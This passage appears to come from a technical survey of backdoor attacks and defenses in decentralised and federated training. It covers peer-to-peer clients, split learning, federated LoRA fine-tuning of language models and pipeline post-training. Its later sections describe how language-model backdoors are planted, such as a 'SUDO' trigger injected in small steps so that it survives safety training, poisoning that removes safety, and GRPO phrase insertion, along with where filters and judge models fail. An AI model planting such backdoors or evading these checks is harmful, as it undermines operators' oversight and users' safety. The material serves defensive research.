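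$$w_i \leftarrow \alpha\, w_i + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\big(\{w_j : j \in \mathcal{N}_i\}\big)$$

The mixing ratio $\alpha$ sets how much the client relies on its own training, and AGG can be an average or a robust rule. There is no global model, so one client's model can contain a backdoor while another's doesn't.

Suppose eight clients have three neighbours each. A to F are honest, and M and N are malicious.

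| Client | Neighbours | Malicious neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, M, N | 2 of 3 |
| B | A, C, D | 0 of 3 |
| C | B, E, M | 1 of 3 |
| D | B, F, N | 1 of 3 |
| E | C, F, M | 1 of 3 |
| F | D, E, N | 1 of 3 |

One parameter carries the backdoor. The honest clients start at 0, the malicious clients M and N always send 1, and honest training doesn't change the parameter. With plain averaging and $\alpha = 0.5$, A reaches 0.33 after one round, and C, D, E and F reach 0.17. B is still at 0 after the first round but rises to 0.11 in the second, because its neighbours, though honest, pass on part of what they received from M and N.

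A server that took the median of all eight values would get 0, because the attacker controls only a quarter of the clients. But the attacker controls two of A's three neighbours, so A receives 0, 1 and 1, and the median of those values is 1. If every client uses the median, A moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.88, while the other honest clients stay at 0.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a backdoor spreads from a single malicious client among 16. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and no defense, the average attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 60% across honest clients and 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours.

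### Clipping or rejecting distant models

A client can use its own model as a reference, because it is the only one the client knows to be honestly trained. Self-centred clipping (SCCLIP), which He, Karimireddy and Jaggi proposed in 2022, limits how far each neighbour can pull the client away from that model. With equal weights for all neighbours, the rule is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{1 - \alpha}{|\mathcal{N}_i|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \mathrm{clip}_M(w_j - w_i)$$

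BALANCE, which Fang and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses an acceptance test instead. Each client measures the distance between each neighbour's model and its own, ignores models whose distance exceeds a threshold, and mixes the rest into its own.

In the example, suppose A clips at 0.2. M and N then move it by 0.07 in the first round instead of 0.33. With BALANCE and a threshold of 0.2, A rejects both and stays at 0. But if M and N send 0.2 instead of 1, A accepts them and moves by 0.07, the same as with clipping. In the next round, A accepts anything up to 0.27, so the attacker can keep moving the reference this way unless honest training pulls it back. With non-IID data, the client must also either loosen the threshold or reject honest neighbours.

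Bouchiha and colleagues propose ABALANCE, a variant that adjusts the threshold to the distances a client observes. It starts from the median distance plus a measure of spread, caps the result at the previous round's threshold, and then lowers it further. The threshold can therefore never rise, even if honest models later move apart.

### What BackDFL measured

The benchmark tests 13 defenses, usually with 20 clients that have ten neighbours each. Three clients (15%) are malicious and poison a quarter of their data. These attackers know the defense but not the graph. Three attackers can't form a majority of any client's ten neighbours, so any failures in this graph must have another cause.

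Bouchiha and colleagues ran the same Neurotoxin attack with and without a server, on phone sensor readings that the model sorts into six activities. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a filter called SPP kept the attack success rate (ASR) at about 16–21%. In peer-to-peer training, the ASR against SPP rose to almost 100%, and Multi-Krum and FLAME also did worse. The ASR was also almost 100% against DeepSight and against clipping with weak noise, but both had already been vulnerable with a server. The researchers attribute the decline to each client seeing too few models to identify outliers reliably, and to the client's own model gradually absorbing the backdoor, which makes malicious models look normal.

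The next table gives ASRs for non-IID data. GTSRB is the traffic-sign dataset, and A3FL and IBA are the attacks that optimize their triggers.

| Defense | Neurotoxin, GTSRB | A3FL, GTSRB | IBA, GTSRB | IBA, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 29.1% | 52.7% | 74.6% | 84.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.3% | 85.1% | 84.1% | 79.3% |
| FLAME | 6.4% | 36.4% | 67.9% | 88.2% |
| SCCLIP | 83.2% | 89.8% | 86.6% | 81.0% |
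| BALANCE | 51.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 85.7% |
| ABALANCE | 9.5% | 7.4% | 37.0% | 91.2% |

Uneven data hurt Multi-Krum most. With IID data, its ASR on GTSRB was at most 6% against all three attacks.

On CIFAR-10, IBA reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 67.7% against every defense, even with IID data. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the dataset that the trigger exploits under any aggregation rule. If so, part of the ASR may not come from poisoning, as in the *BackFed* tests of the same attack.

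These figures are for the worst-affected honest client, so they are higher than the average. They may also count test inputs that already belong to the target class. With the best defenses, they were 11–12% on ten-class MNIST and about 16% on the six-class sensor data, roughly what a clean model would produce if the test included that class.

In the table, ABALANCE has the lowest ASRs on GTSRB against A3FL and IBA, but its results depend on the training settings. When clients trained on batches of 16 images instead of 32, its ASR against A3FL rose from 7.4% to 57.6%, close to the 61.2% without a defense.

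The shape of the graph also affects both the attack and the defenses. On the sensor data, the undefended ASR peaked at 65.3% with 50 clients that had ten neighbours each, and at 97.8% on a ring, where each client has two. Yet norm clipping, DeepSight and SPP brought the ASR back down within 16–24 rounds on the ring and failed to do so within 50 rounds on graphs with many shortcuts. Only ABALANCE and UBAR, which also tests neighbours' models on the client's own data, suppressed the backdoor on all six graphs. Bouchiha and colleagues say that every defense fails on harder tasks regardless of the graph, but they compared graphs only on this easy task and with one attack.

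A client can also protect itself by raising $\alpha$, which gives its neighbours less weight. On GTSRB, lowering $\alpha$ made backdoors last longer under the more permissive defenses, but raising it reduced accuracy because the client learned less from other clients' data.

### Asking other neighbours for confirmation

Biswas and colleagues use an advantage that peer-to-peer training still offers: several honest clients usually receive the same malicious model. Their defense, ARGUS, has these clients compare what they find in it:

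1. A client searches each neighbour's model for a small patch that makes it put the client's images in one class, much as FLIP does. If the patch works well enough, the client flags the model.
2. It asks the sender's other neighbours what patch they found in that model.
3. It rejects the model if at least $\kappa$ of them found a similar patch.
4. After repeated rejections, it permanently stops accepting models from that sender.

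The confirmation step guards against false alarms caused by uneven data. A client with mostly bird photographs may send a model that leans towards "bird", and a neighbour's search may then find a patch that produces that label. But that patch depends on the neighbour's own images, so two neighbours tend to find unrelated patterns. If the model contains a real patch backdoor, their searches tend to find patches in the same part of the image.

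The main experiments used 16 clients with three neighbours each and two malicious clients. The table includes a defense from Syros and colleagues that clips neighbours' updates more tightly than the client's own, and an ideal filter that is given the attackers' identities. CIFAR-10 was split with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.25. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Defense | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet | ASR, Tiny ImageNet |
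|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 78.0% | 28.3% | 46.9% |
| Clipping | 31.0% | 29.3% | 20.0% | 9.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 41.5% | 17.8% | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| ARGUS | 45.6% | 6.9% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| Ideal filter | 48.4% | 0.1% | 48.2% | 0.0% |

Without confirmation, clients rejected 82% of the updates they received on CIFAR-10. Confirmation reduced this to 14%, about the share that came from the attackers.

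To preserve their backdoor, the attackers ignored the models they received, so their models drifted away from the honest ones. This drift probably helped Multi-Krum and explains why clean accuracy was so low without a defense. The attackers also tried to frame honest clients, but only by reporting random patches, which are unlikely to match anyone else's.

ARGUS needs each client to have at least $\kappa + 1$ honest neighbours and assumes that a malicious client sends all its neighbours the same model. An attacker could send the backdoored model to one neighbour and a clean model to the rest, who would find no backdoor to confirm. Neighbours could guard against this by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received. The patch search also isn't designed for semantic triggers, which Biswas and colleagues leave as an open problem.

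### Why split learning needs a different defense

Split learning is meant for clients whose devices are too weak to train a whole network. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) studies the U-shaped version, in which the client runs the first layers (the head) and the last layers (the tail), and the server runs everything between them (the backbone). In the paper's ResNet-18, the client's parts contain about 15,000 of the 11.2 million parameters.

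1. The client runs its data through the head and sends the output to the server.
2. The server runs that output through the backbone and returns the result.
3. The client runs the result through the tail and compares the predictions with its labels.
4. The gradients travel back through the tail, backbone and head, and each side updates its own parameters.
5. When the client has finished, it passes the head and tail to the next client, which continues with the same backbone.

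The data and labels stay with the client. In the simpler two-part version, the server runs all the later layers, including the last.

Sequential training gives a malicious client more influence than federated averaging does. Its changes are not diluted by averaging, so the next client starts from the full backdoored model even if the malicious client does not scale up its update. In U-shaped split learning, the malicious client also computes the loss, so it can send the server any gradients it chooses.

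Filters such as Krum and FLAME are designed for updates that start from the same model. In sequential training, each client starts from its predecessor's result, so two clients with identical data would still produce different updates. Looking for attackers at the end of a round doesn't help either, because every client that trained after a malicious one may have inherited its backdoor.

An attacker can also manipulate the embeddings, or layer outputs, that it sends to the server. *SecureSplit* (2026) proposes that the server identify and exclude poisoned embeddings. This defense assumes that most of the training data are clean.

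### SafeSplit: returning to an earlier state

SafeSplit checks the backbone after each client and returns to an earlier state if the newest looks suspicious. With $N$ clients, the server works as follows:

1. It stores the last $N$ states of the backbone.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform to the change each client made and keeps the low frequencies, which new behaviour should affect most. Each state's first score is the sum of its distances to the closest $N/2 + 1$ states.
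3. It calculates a second score from the angles between backbone states, such as

$$\theta_t = \arccos\left(\frac{B_t \cdot B_{t-1}}{\lVert B_t \rVert\,\lVert B_{t-1} \rVert}\right)$$

where $B_t$ is the backbone after training step $t$. The score measures how quickly these angles change over time.

4. It accepts a state only if both scores are among the lowest $N/2 + 1$.
5. The next client continues from the most recent accepted state, with the head and tail that belong to it.

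Suppose client 3 is malicious and its state fails the check. Client 4 then starts from client 2's model, so client 3's work has no effect. Client 3 can still train in the next round, so a false alarm doesn't permanently exclude an honest client.

With ten clients, six states pass each check and four fail, even when nobody is attacking. At least two states therefore always pass both checks. If honest clients' ranks were random and the two scores independent, the newest state would pass both checks only 36% of the time. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, clean accuracy after 50 rounds was slightly lower with SafeSplit (66.6%) than without it (69.3%).

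The main tests of SafeSplit used ten clients, two of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, SafeSplit reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a semantic backdoor triggered by cars in front of striped walls from 59.3% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 66.6% to 62.7%. When the triggers were visible patches, SafeSplit kept the ASR at or below 3.4% on five datasets.

Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who added either score, or both, to their training loss, but the attack success rate stayed at zero. Another attacker trained the backdoor only into the tail, which the server can't see, but this attack failed even without a defense.

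These tests cover fairly heavy poisoning and mild differences between clients' data. Malicious clients poisoned at least 25% of their data, and even in the most uneven split, each client drew 60% of its data from all classes. Earlier detectors had more trouble with lighter poisoning and more uneven data.

### ZORRO: making clients prove that they ran the check

Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues (2025), in *ZORRO*, move the inspection to the clients, who can see the head and tail. A malicious client has no reason to report its own backdoor, so each client must prove in zero knowledge that it ran the check correctly:

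1. The client receives three earlier versions of the head and tail, with a pointer to the one it should use. It checks them against hashes from the server.
2. It trains from the recommended version, which gives it four versions in total.
3. It scores each version by adding up the absolute values of the low frequencies in that version's update.
4. It divides the oldest version's score by 0.7 and multiplies the newest version's score by 0.7, to favour recent work.
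5. It discards the version with the highest score and recommends the one with the lowest.
6. It proves to the server and the next client that it followed these steps, then passes on the remaining versions.

Suppose the scores, from oldest to newest, are 10, 11, 10 and 12. After the adjustment they are 14.3, 11, 10 and 8.4, so the client drops the oldest version and recommends its own. If a malicious client's version scored 30, the adjusted score would be 21, and the client would have to drop it or fail the proof. But a score of 14 would become 9.8, and that version would be the next client's starting point.

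Calculating the cosine transform inside a zero-knowledge proof would take too long. If $U$ holds a version's parameter changes as a square matrix and $C$ is the fixed transform matrix, the transform is $D = C U C^{\top}$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$, and the client proves only that

$$D r = C\big(U (C^{\top} r)\big)$$

This check needs only matrix-vector products, and a wrong $D$ is very unlikely to pass it repeatedly. Sheybani and colleagues found it about 100 times faster than proving the whole transform.

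With two malicious clients out of ten, ZORRO reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 from 93.3% to 4.5%, with clean accuracy of 73.0%. The abstract gives an ASR below 6%, but the average on MNIST was 37.0%. Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to one of three runs, in which they think the trigger happened to fool a clean model. ZORRO removed every malicious version in those runs, which supports this explanation, but an ideal filter had an ASR of zero in the same test.

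An adapted version of SafeSplit had an attack success rate of 12.2% and clean accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 3.2% and 73.5% for ZORRO. The adapted version compared only the few models in ZORRO's queue and used only the frequency distances, so the comparison doesn't test the full SafeSplit.

ZORRO needs at least one clean version of the model to start from, but not an honest majority. Most experiments began with three rounds of honest training. Alternatively, every client can first train separately from the same random model, and the last client uses ZORRO to choose among the results.

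The defense added less than ten seconds for a million client-side parameters. Communication stayed below 200 MB for up to ten million parameters. The largest client model tested for memory, with about 420,000 parameters, needed 943 MB, compared with 860 MB for ordinary split training on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. But the researchers timed the proofs on a powerful server, so a phone would probably take longer.

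ZORRO's proof covers the head and tail but not the backbone, whereas SafeSplit inspects only the backbone. A malicious client could leave the head and tail almost unchanged, which would give it a very low score, and use its gradients to plant the backdoor in the backbone. The tail-only attack tested in SafeSplit failed, which suggests that a backdoor has to change the backbone, so the backbone attack would be important to test against ZORRO.

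## Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations that fine-tune a language model together usually each hold the whole model, unlike clients in split learning. They freeze its original weights, train a small add-on called an adapter, and exchange only the adapter. Most of this work is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of requests and responses.

### Why averaging adapters is inexact

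The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The rank $r$ is small, so the adapter has few parameters. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter with 16.8 million parameters for Llama-2-7B, which has 6.7 billion.

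In each round, clients train $A$ and $B$ on their own data, and the server usually averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. But the model uses the product of $A$ and $B$, and the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers and $c = 1$. Client 1 returns $B_1 = 1$ and $A_1 = 4$, and client 2 returns $B_2 = 4$ and $A_2 = 1$. Both clients want to add 4 to the weight. The server averages the factors to 2.5 and 2.5, so it adds 6.25:

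$$\bar B \bar A = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}(4 + 1 + 16 + 4)$$

The two middle terms mix one client's $B$ with the other's $A$. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the resulting error compounds over successive rounds.

The server could average the products instead, but the result usually has too high a rank to fit into one adapter. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) reduces the average to rank $r$, which makes it approximate. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) keeps the averaged factors and adds the leftover error (−2.25 in the example) to the frozen weights.

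The mismatch also affects filters that compare updates by distance or direction. The two clients' factors, (1, 4) and (4, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.47, although both clients make the same change to the model. Clipping has a similar problem, because multiplying both factors by 10 multiplies their product by 100. Honest clients start each round from the same factors, so their factors usually differ less than in this example, but a malicious client can choose any factors. A server could avoid the problem by comparing products. The filter failures described below may have other causes, so they don't show how much this mismatch matters.

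### Backdoors in free text

The trigger in a language model can be a rare word, an ordinary phrase or a writing style. Chen and colleagues tested five attacks for each of four behaviours an attacker might want to trigger, with up to four of the ten clients malicious. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama-2-7B-Chat under plain averaging, and how often the same behaviour occurred without the trigger.

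| Attacker's goal | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 40–47% | 43–57% |
| Respond with negative sentiment | 0–3% | 44–92% |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 0–1% | 40–91% |
| Give a false sentiment label | 37–51% | 67–74% |

The second and third rows show clear backdoors. In the first row, the model answered harmful requests almost as often without the trigger as with it, so the attack mostly made the model less safe in general.

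Measuring a backdoor's success is harder in text than in images because the same behaviour can take many forms. If the attacker wants one fixed sentence, testers can look for an exact match. For refusals, they can search for phrases such as "I cannot". For harmful answers, they often use another language model as a judge.

Methods of judging whether a response is safe can disagree widely. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model tuned without any attack gave safe responses to 79% of harmful requests according to a phrase search, but only 43% according to a judge model. As with optimized image triggers, an attack success rate needs a baseline measured the same way.

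### Removing safety through training data

Ye and colleagues studied an attack that needs no trigger. Malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which they can take from public safety datasets or generate with another model. The shared model then becomes more likely to answer any harmful request. Like a backdoor, this change is hard to notice in ordinary use, though it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. In one test, the score for general helpfulness fell only from 4.19 to 4.14.

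The experiments used Llama-2-7B and ten clients, three of them malicious. The server sampled three clients per round for 100 rounds. The table shows the share of responses that the judge model classified as safe, for two sets of training data used by the honest clients.

| Setting | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 43.3% |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26.0% | 12.3% |
| Attack, best of six defenses | 27.9% | 14.0% |
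| Repair with an existing dataset | 44.2% | 17.5% |
| Repair with data from another model | 84.2% | 82.1% |
| Repair with data from the tuned model | 72.9% | 57.7% |

The six defenses included Krum, the median, trimmed mean and FoolsGold. Ye and colleagues attribute their failure to the similarity between the honest and malicious tasks, which both train the model to answer directly and in detail. In a separate test with four malicious clients out of ten, the updates did not form clusters by cosine similarity, and Krum gave no weight to two honest clients.

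The main test was also unusually hard for these defenses. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients and $n$ is the number of updates, so with three updates per round it doesn't allow even one malicious client. Malicious clients were the majority in about 18% of rounds. According to the abstract, existing defenses improved safety by at most 4%, but the paper's tables include a gain of 5.4 points as measured by the judge model and 15 points as measured by phrase search.

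After federated training, the server repairs the adapter by tuning it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which pair ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe responses. A language model can write both kinds of example. To get safe responses, the server adds a reminder that the request is unsafe.

Repairing the model with another model's data made it safer than it had been without an attack, so part of the gain comes from extra safety training rather than from undoing the damage. The server's operator also knew which behaviour to correct. Training on safety examples without the trigger may not remove a backdoor that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

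### When malicious updates agree too closely

Chen and colleagues also found that existing filters did little to stop attacks. In the strongest refusal attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 91.0% under plain averaging, 89.3% with FLAME and 90.1% with FreqFed. But unlike Ye and colleagues, they found that malicious updates resembled each other more than honest ones did, a pattern that a filter could use. The attackers in *FedGraph* shared a trigger and a target, which may explain the difference.

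FedGraph links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each client by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and how close it is to the other clients in the graph. It clusters these descriptions with HDBSCAN and drops the clients outside the main cluster. FedGraph reduced the ASR in that refusal attack to zero.

According to the abstract, FedGraph consistently reduces attack success rates to below 10%, but the results include 18% for another refusal attack and 37–46% for false labels on the same model. The false-label rates were about as high without the trigger, so those labels may be ordinary errors. Like FoolsGold, FedGraph has less to detect when there is only one attacker.

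### Poisoned data on honest clients

All these filters look for malicious clients, but an honest client can still train on poisoned data. Organisations often tune models on public datasets or conversations with users, and an attacker can add examples to either.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested the effect of poisoned data on two 7B models with ten honest clients. When 2% of every client's data was poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 70%. Each client's update moved the model only slightly towards the backdoor, but these changes were in the same direction and added up. The adapters had a rank of only 4, so a small adapter doesn't prevent a backdoor. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a lower rank made backdoors harder to plant, but it studied a malicious server and compared much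 higher ranks, 512 and 1,024.

Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed when more did. Both rules need a majority of clean updates, which honest clients normally provide. If every client has a few poisoned examples, there may be no clean updates even when all the clients are honest.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, therefore look for poisoned examples instead of malicious clients. Many different triggered requests lead to the same answer, and a model tends to learn this simple pattern through low-frequency changes. The defense runs once before training:

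1. Each client computes the gradient of every training example for the $B$ matrix in the model's last layer. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each gradient.
2. It reduces the results to two dimensions and clusters them with two methods, keeping the clearer clustering. If neither separates the examples well, it treats them all as clean.
3. It sends the server the average transformed gradient of its largest cluster.
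4. The server clusters these averages and returns the centre of the largest group.
5. Each client adds this centre to its own data as an extra point and clusters again. It trains only on the examples in the same cluster as the centre.

Suppose 140 of a client's 200 examples are poisoned. The poisoned examples then form its largest cluster, so on its own the client would keep the wrong ones. If most other clients have mainly clean data, the server's centre should fall among the 60 clean examples and correct the mistake.

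The main experiments on ProtegoFed used 25 clients, each with 10% poisoned data, and covered four question-answering datasets and four attacks. ProtegoFed found 92–100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero in every test. On WebQA, with rare tokens as triggers, the ASR was 98.1% without a defense and 96.8% with Krum. GraCeFul, an earlier method that each client ran alone, left ASRs of 30–80% on WebQA but reduced them to zero on FreebaseQA, so clients don't always need the server's help.

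ProtegoFed also reduced the ASR to zero on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The inspection took about 13 seconds, or roughly 1% of training time. When no data was poisoned, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the server needs to see each client's average separately, and ordinary secure aggregation would hide these averages.

The defense fails if most data on all clients are poisoned. It worked when 60% of clients had mostly poisoned data, but those clients were split between two attackers with different triggers, so the 40% with mostly clean data could still form the largest group. A single attacker who poisoned the whole 60% might control the server's centre.

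Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who linked one trigger to four answers to make the pattern more complex. ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but this was a weak test because the ASR was below 1% even without a defense. When 40% of clients were actively malicious, ProtegoFed alone left an ASR of 40.3%, and adding FreqFed reduced it to zero. An operator facing both threats would need to inspect both examples and updates.

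### Questioning a neighbour's adapter

Clients can also exchange adapters without a server. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) tested such a network of 16 clients, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a secret word. Without a defense, the average attack success rate (ASR) among its neighbours was 48–63%.

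ARGUS finds image triggers by adjusting pixels, which has no direct equivalent in text. The new defense, CHORUS, instead tests how each adapter responds to prompts:

- The client shows the adapter an example in which a request containing an arbitrary word gets a refusal, then sends a similar request with the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor copies the refusal more readily, even though the word isn't the real trigger. Everyone who received the adapter votes on the result.
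- The client also collects refusals that the adapter produces when the example is helpful. It checks how much showing each refusal raises the adapter's probability of repeating it, compared with the client's own adapter. A small increase suggests that the adapter has already memorised the sentence.

In the main setting, the two tests missed 10% and 8% of the malicious adapters when used alone, but none when used together. CHORUS reduced the neighbours' average ASR to at most 2.2% and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. It requires most of each client's neighbours to be honest. Its prompts are designed for refusals, so other backdoors would need different tests.

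### Joint training over the internet

Volunteers or companies can also split a language model itself between computers. In pipeline training, each computer holds a group of layers, called a stage, and passes its outputs to the next. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker control of the second of four stages of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The attacker couldn't see the text or change the training data.

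The attacker first trained a private copy of the model to answer harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", changing only its own stage. During the joint training, it added this change in ten equal parts, one every 25 steps. The final model answered 94% of harmful requests containing the trigger, compared with about 20% after training without an attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of requests. The same safety training erased a backdoor that the attacker had added all at once.

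Krum and similar rules have nothing to compare if only one computer holds a stage. Ersoy and colleagues expect the attack to work in reinforcement learning too, but they tested only supervised training of this 1B model and did not test any defenses against the injection.

In decentralised reinforcement learning, computers can share answers instead of parameters. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attacked group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the training signal is

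$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of four answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Each correct answer then has a training signal of +1, which applies to every word in it. If an attacker inserts an unrelated phrase into a correct solution, training rewards the phrase along with the mathematics. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that attackers can't do this when one trusted operator generates all the answers.

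With 25% malicious participation, honest 1.5B models learned to insert the phrase in almost 100% of answers within about 40 steps. A second attack taught models that 2 and 2 make 5, with a success rate of about 90%, and a third taught them to import the attacker's code library, with a success rate above 50%. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of answers. The attacks also worked on 3B models. The phrase and length attacks have no trigger, while the arithmetic attack acts more like a semantic backdoor because it affects only problems that combine 2 and 2.

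Blagoev and colleagues tested two defenses. The first rejects an answer if any word or word fragment falls outside the shared model's 50 most likely choices at that point. It stopped the phrase and code attacks but not the other two, and it works only if all computers have the same model. The second uses a 14B language model as a judge. It also stopped the phrase and code attacks, and the models eventually unlearned the false arithmetic, but answers still became longer. The judge also rejected about a quarter of correct reference solutions. A 32B judge accepted 37% of the answers with the inserted phrase, compared with 3.75% for the 14B judge.

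None of the attackers tried to evade these defenses. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that an attacker could write answers that manipulate the judge, but they didn't test this. They also propose that computers with identical models publish their random seeds, so that others can regenerate each answer exactly and reject any that differ. That would require every machine to get identical results from the same calculations, and they left it for future work.
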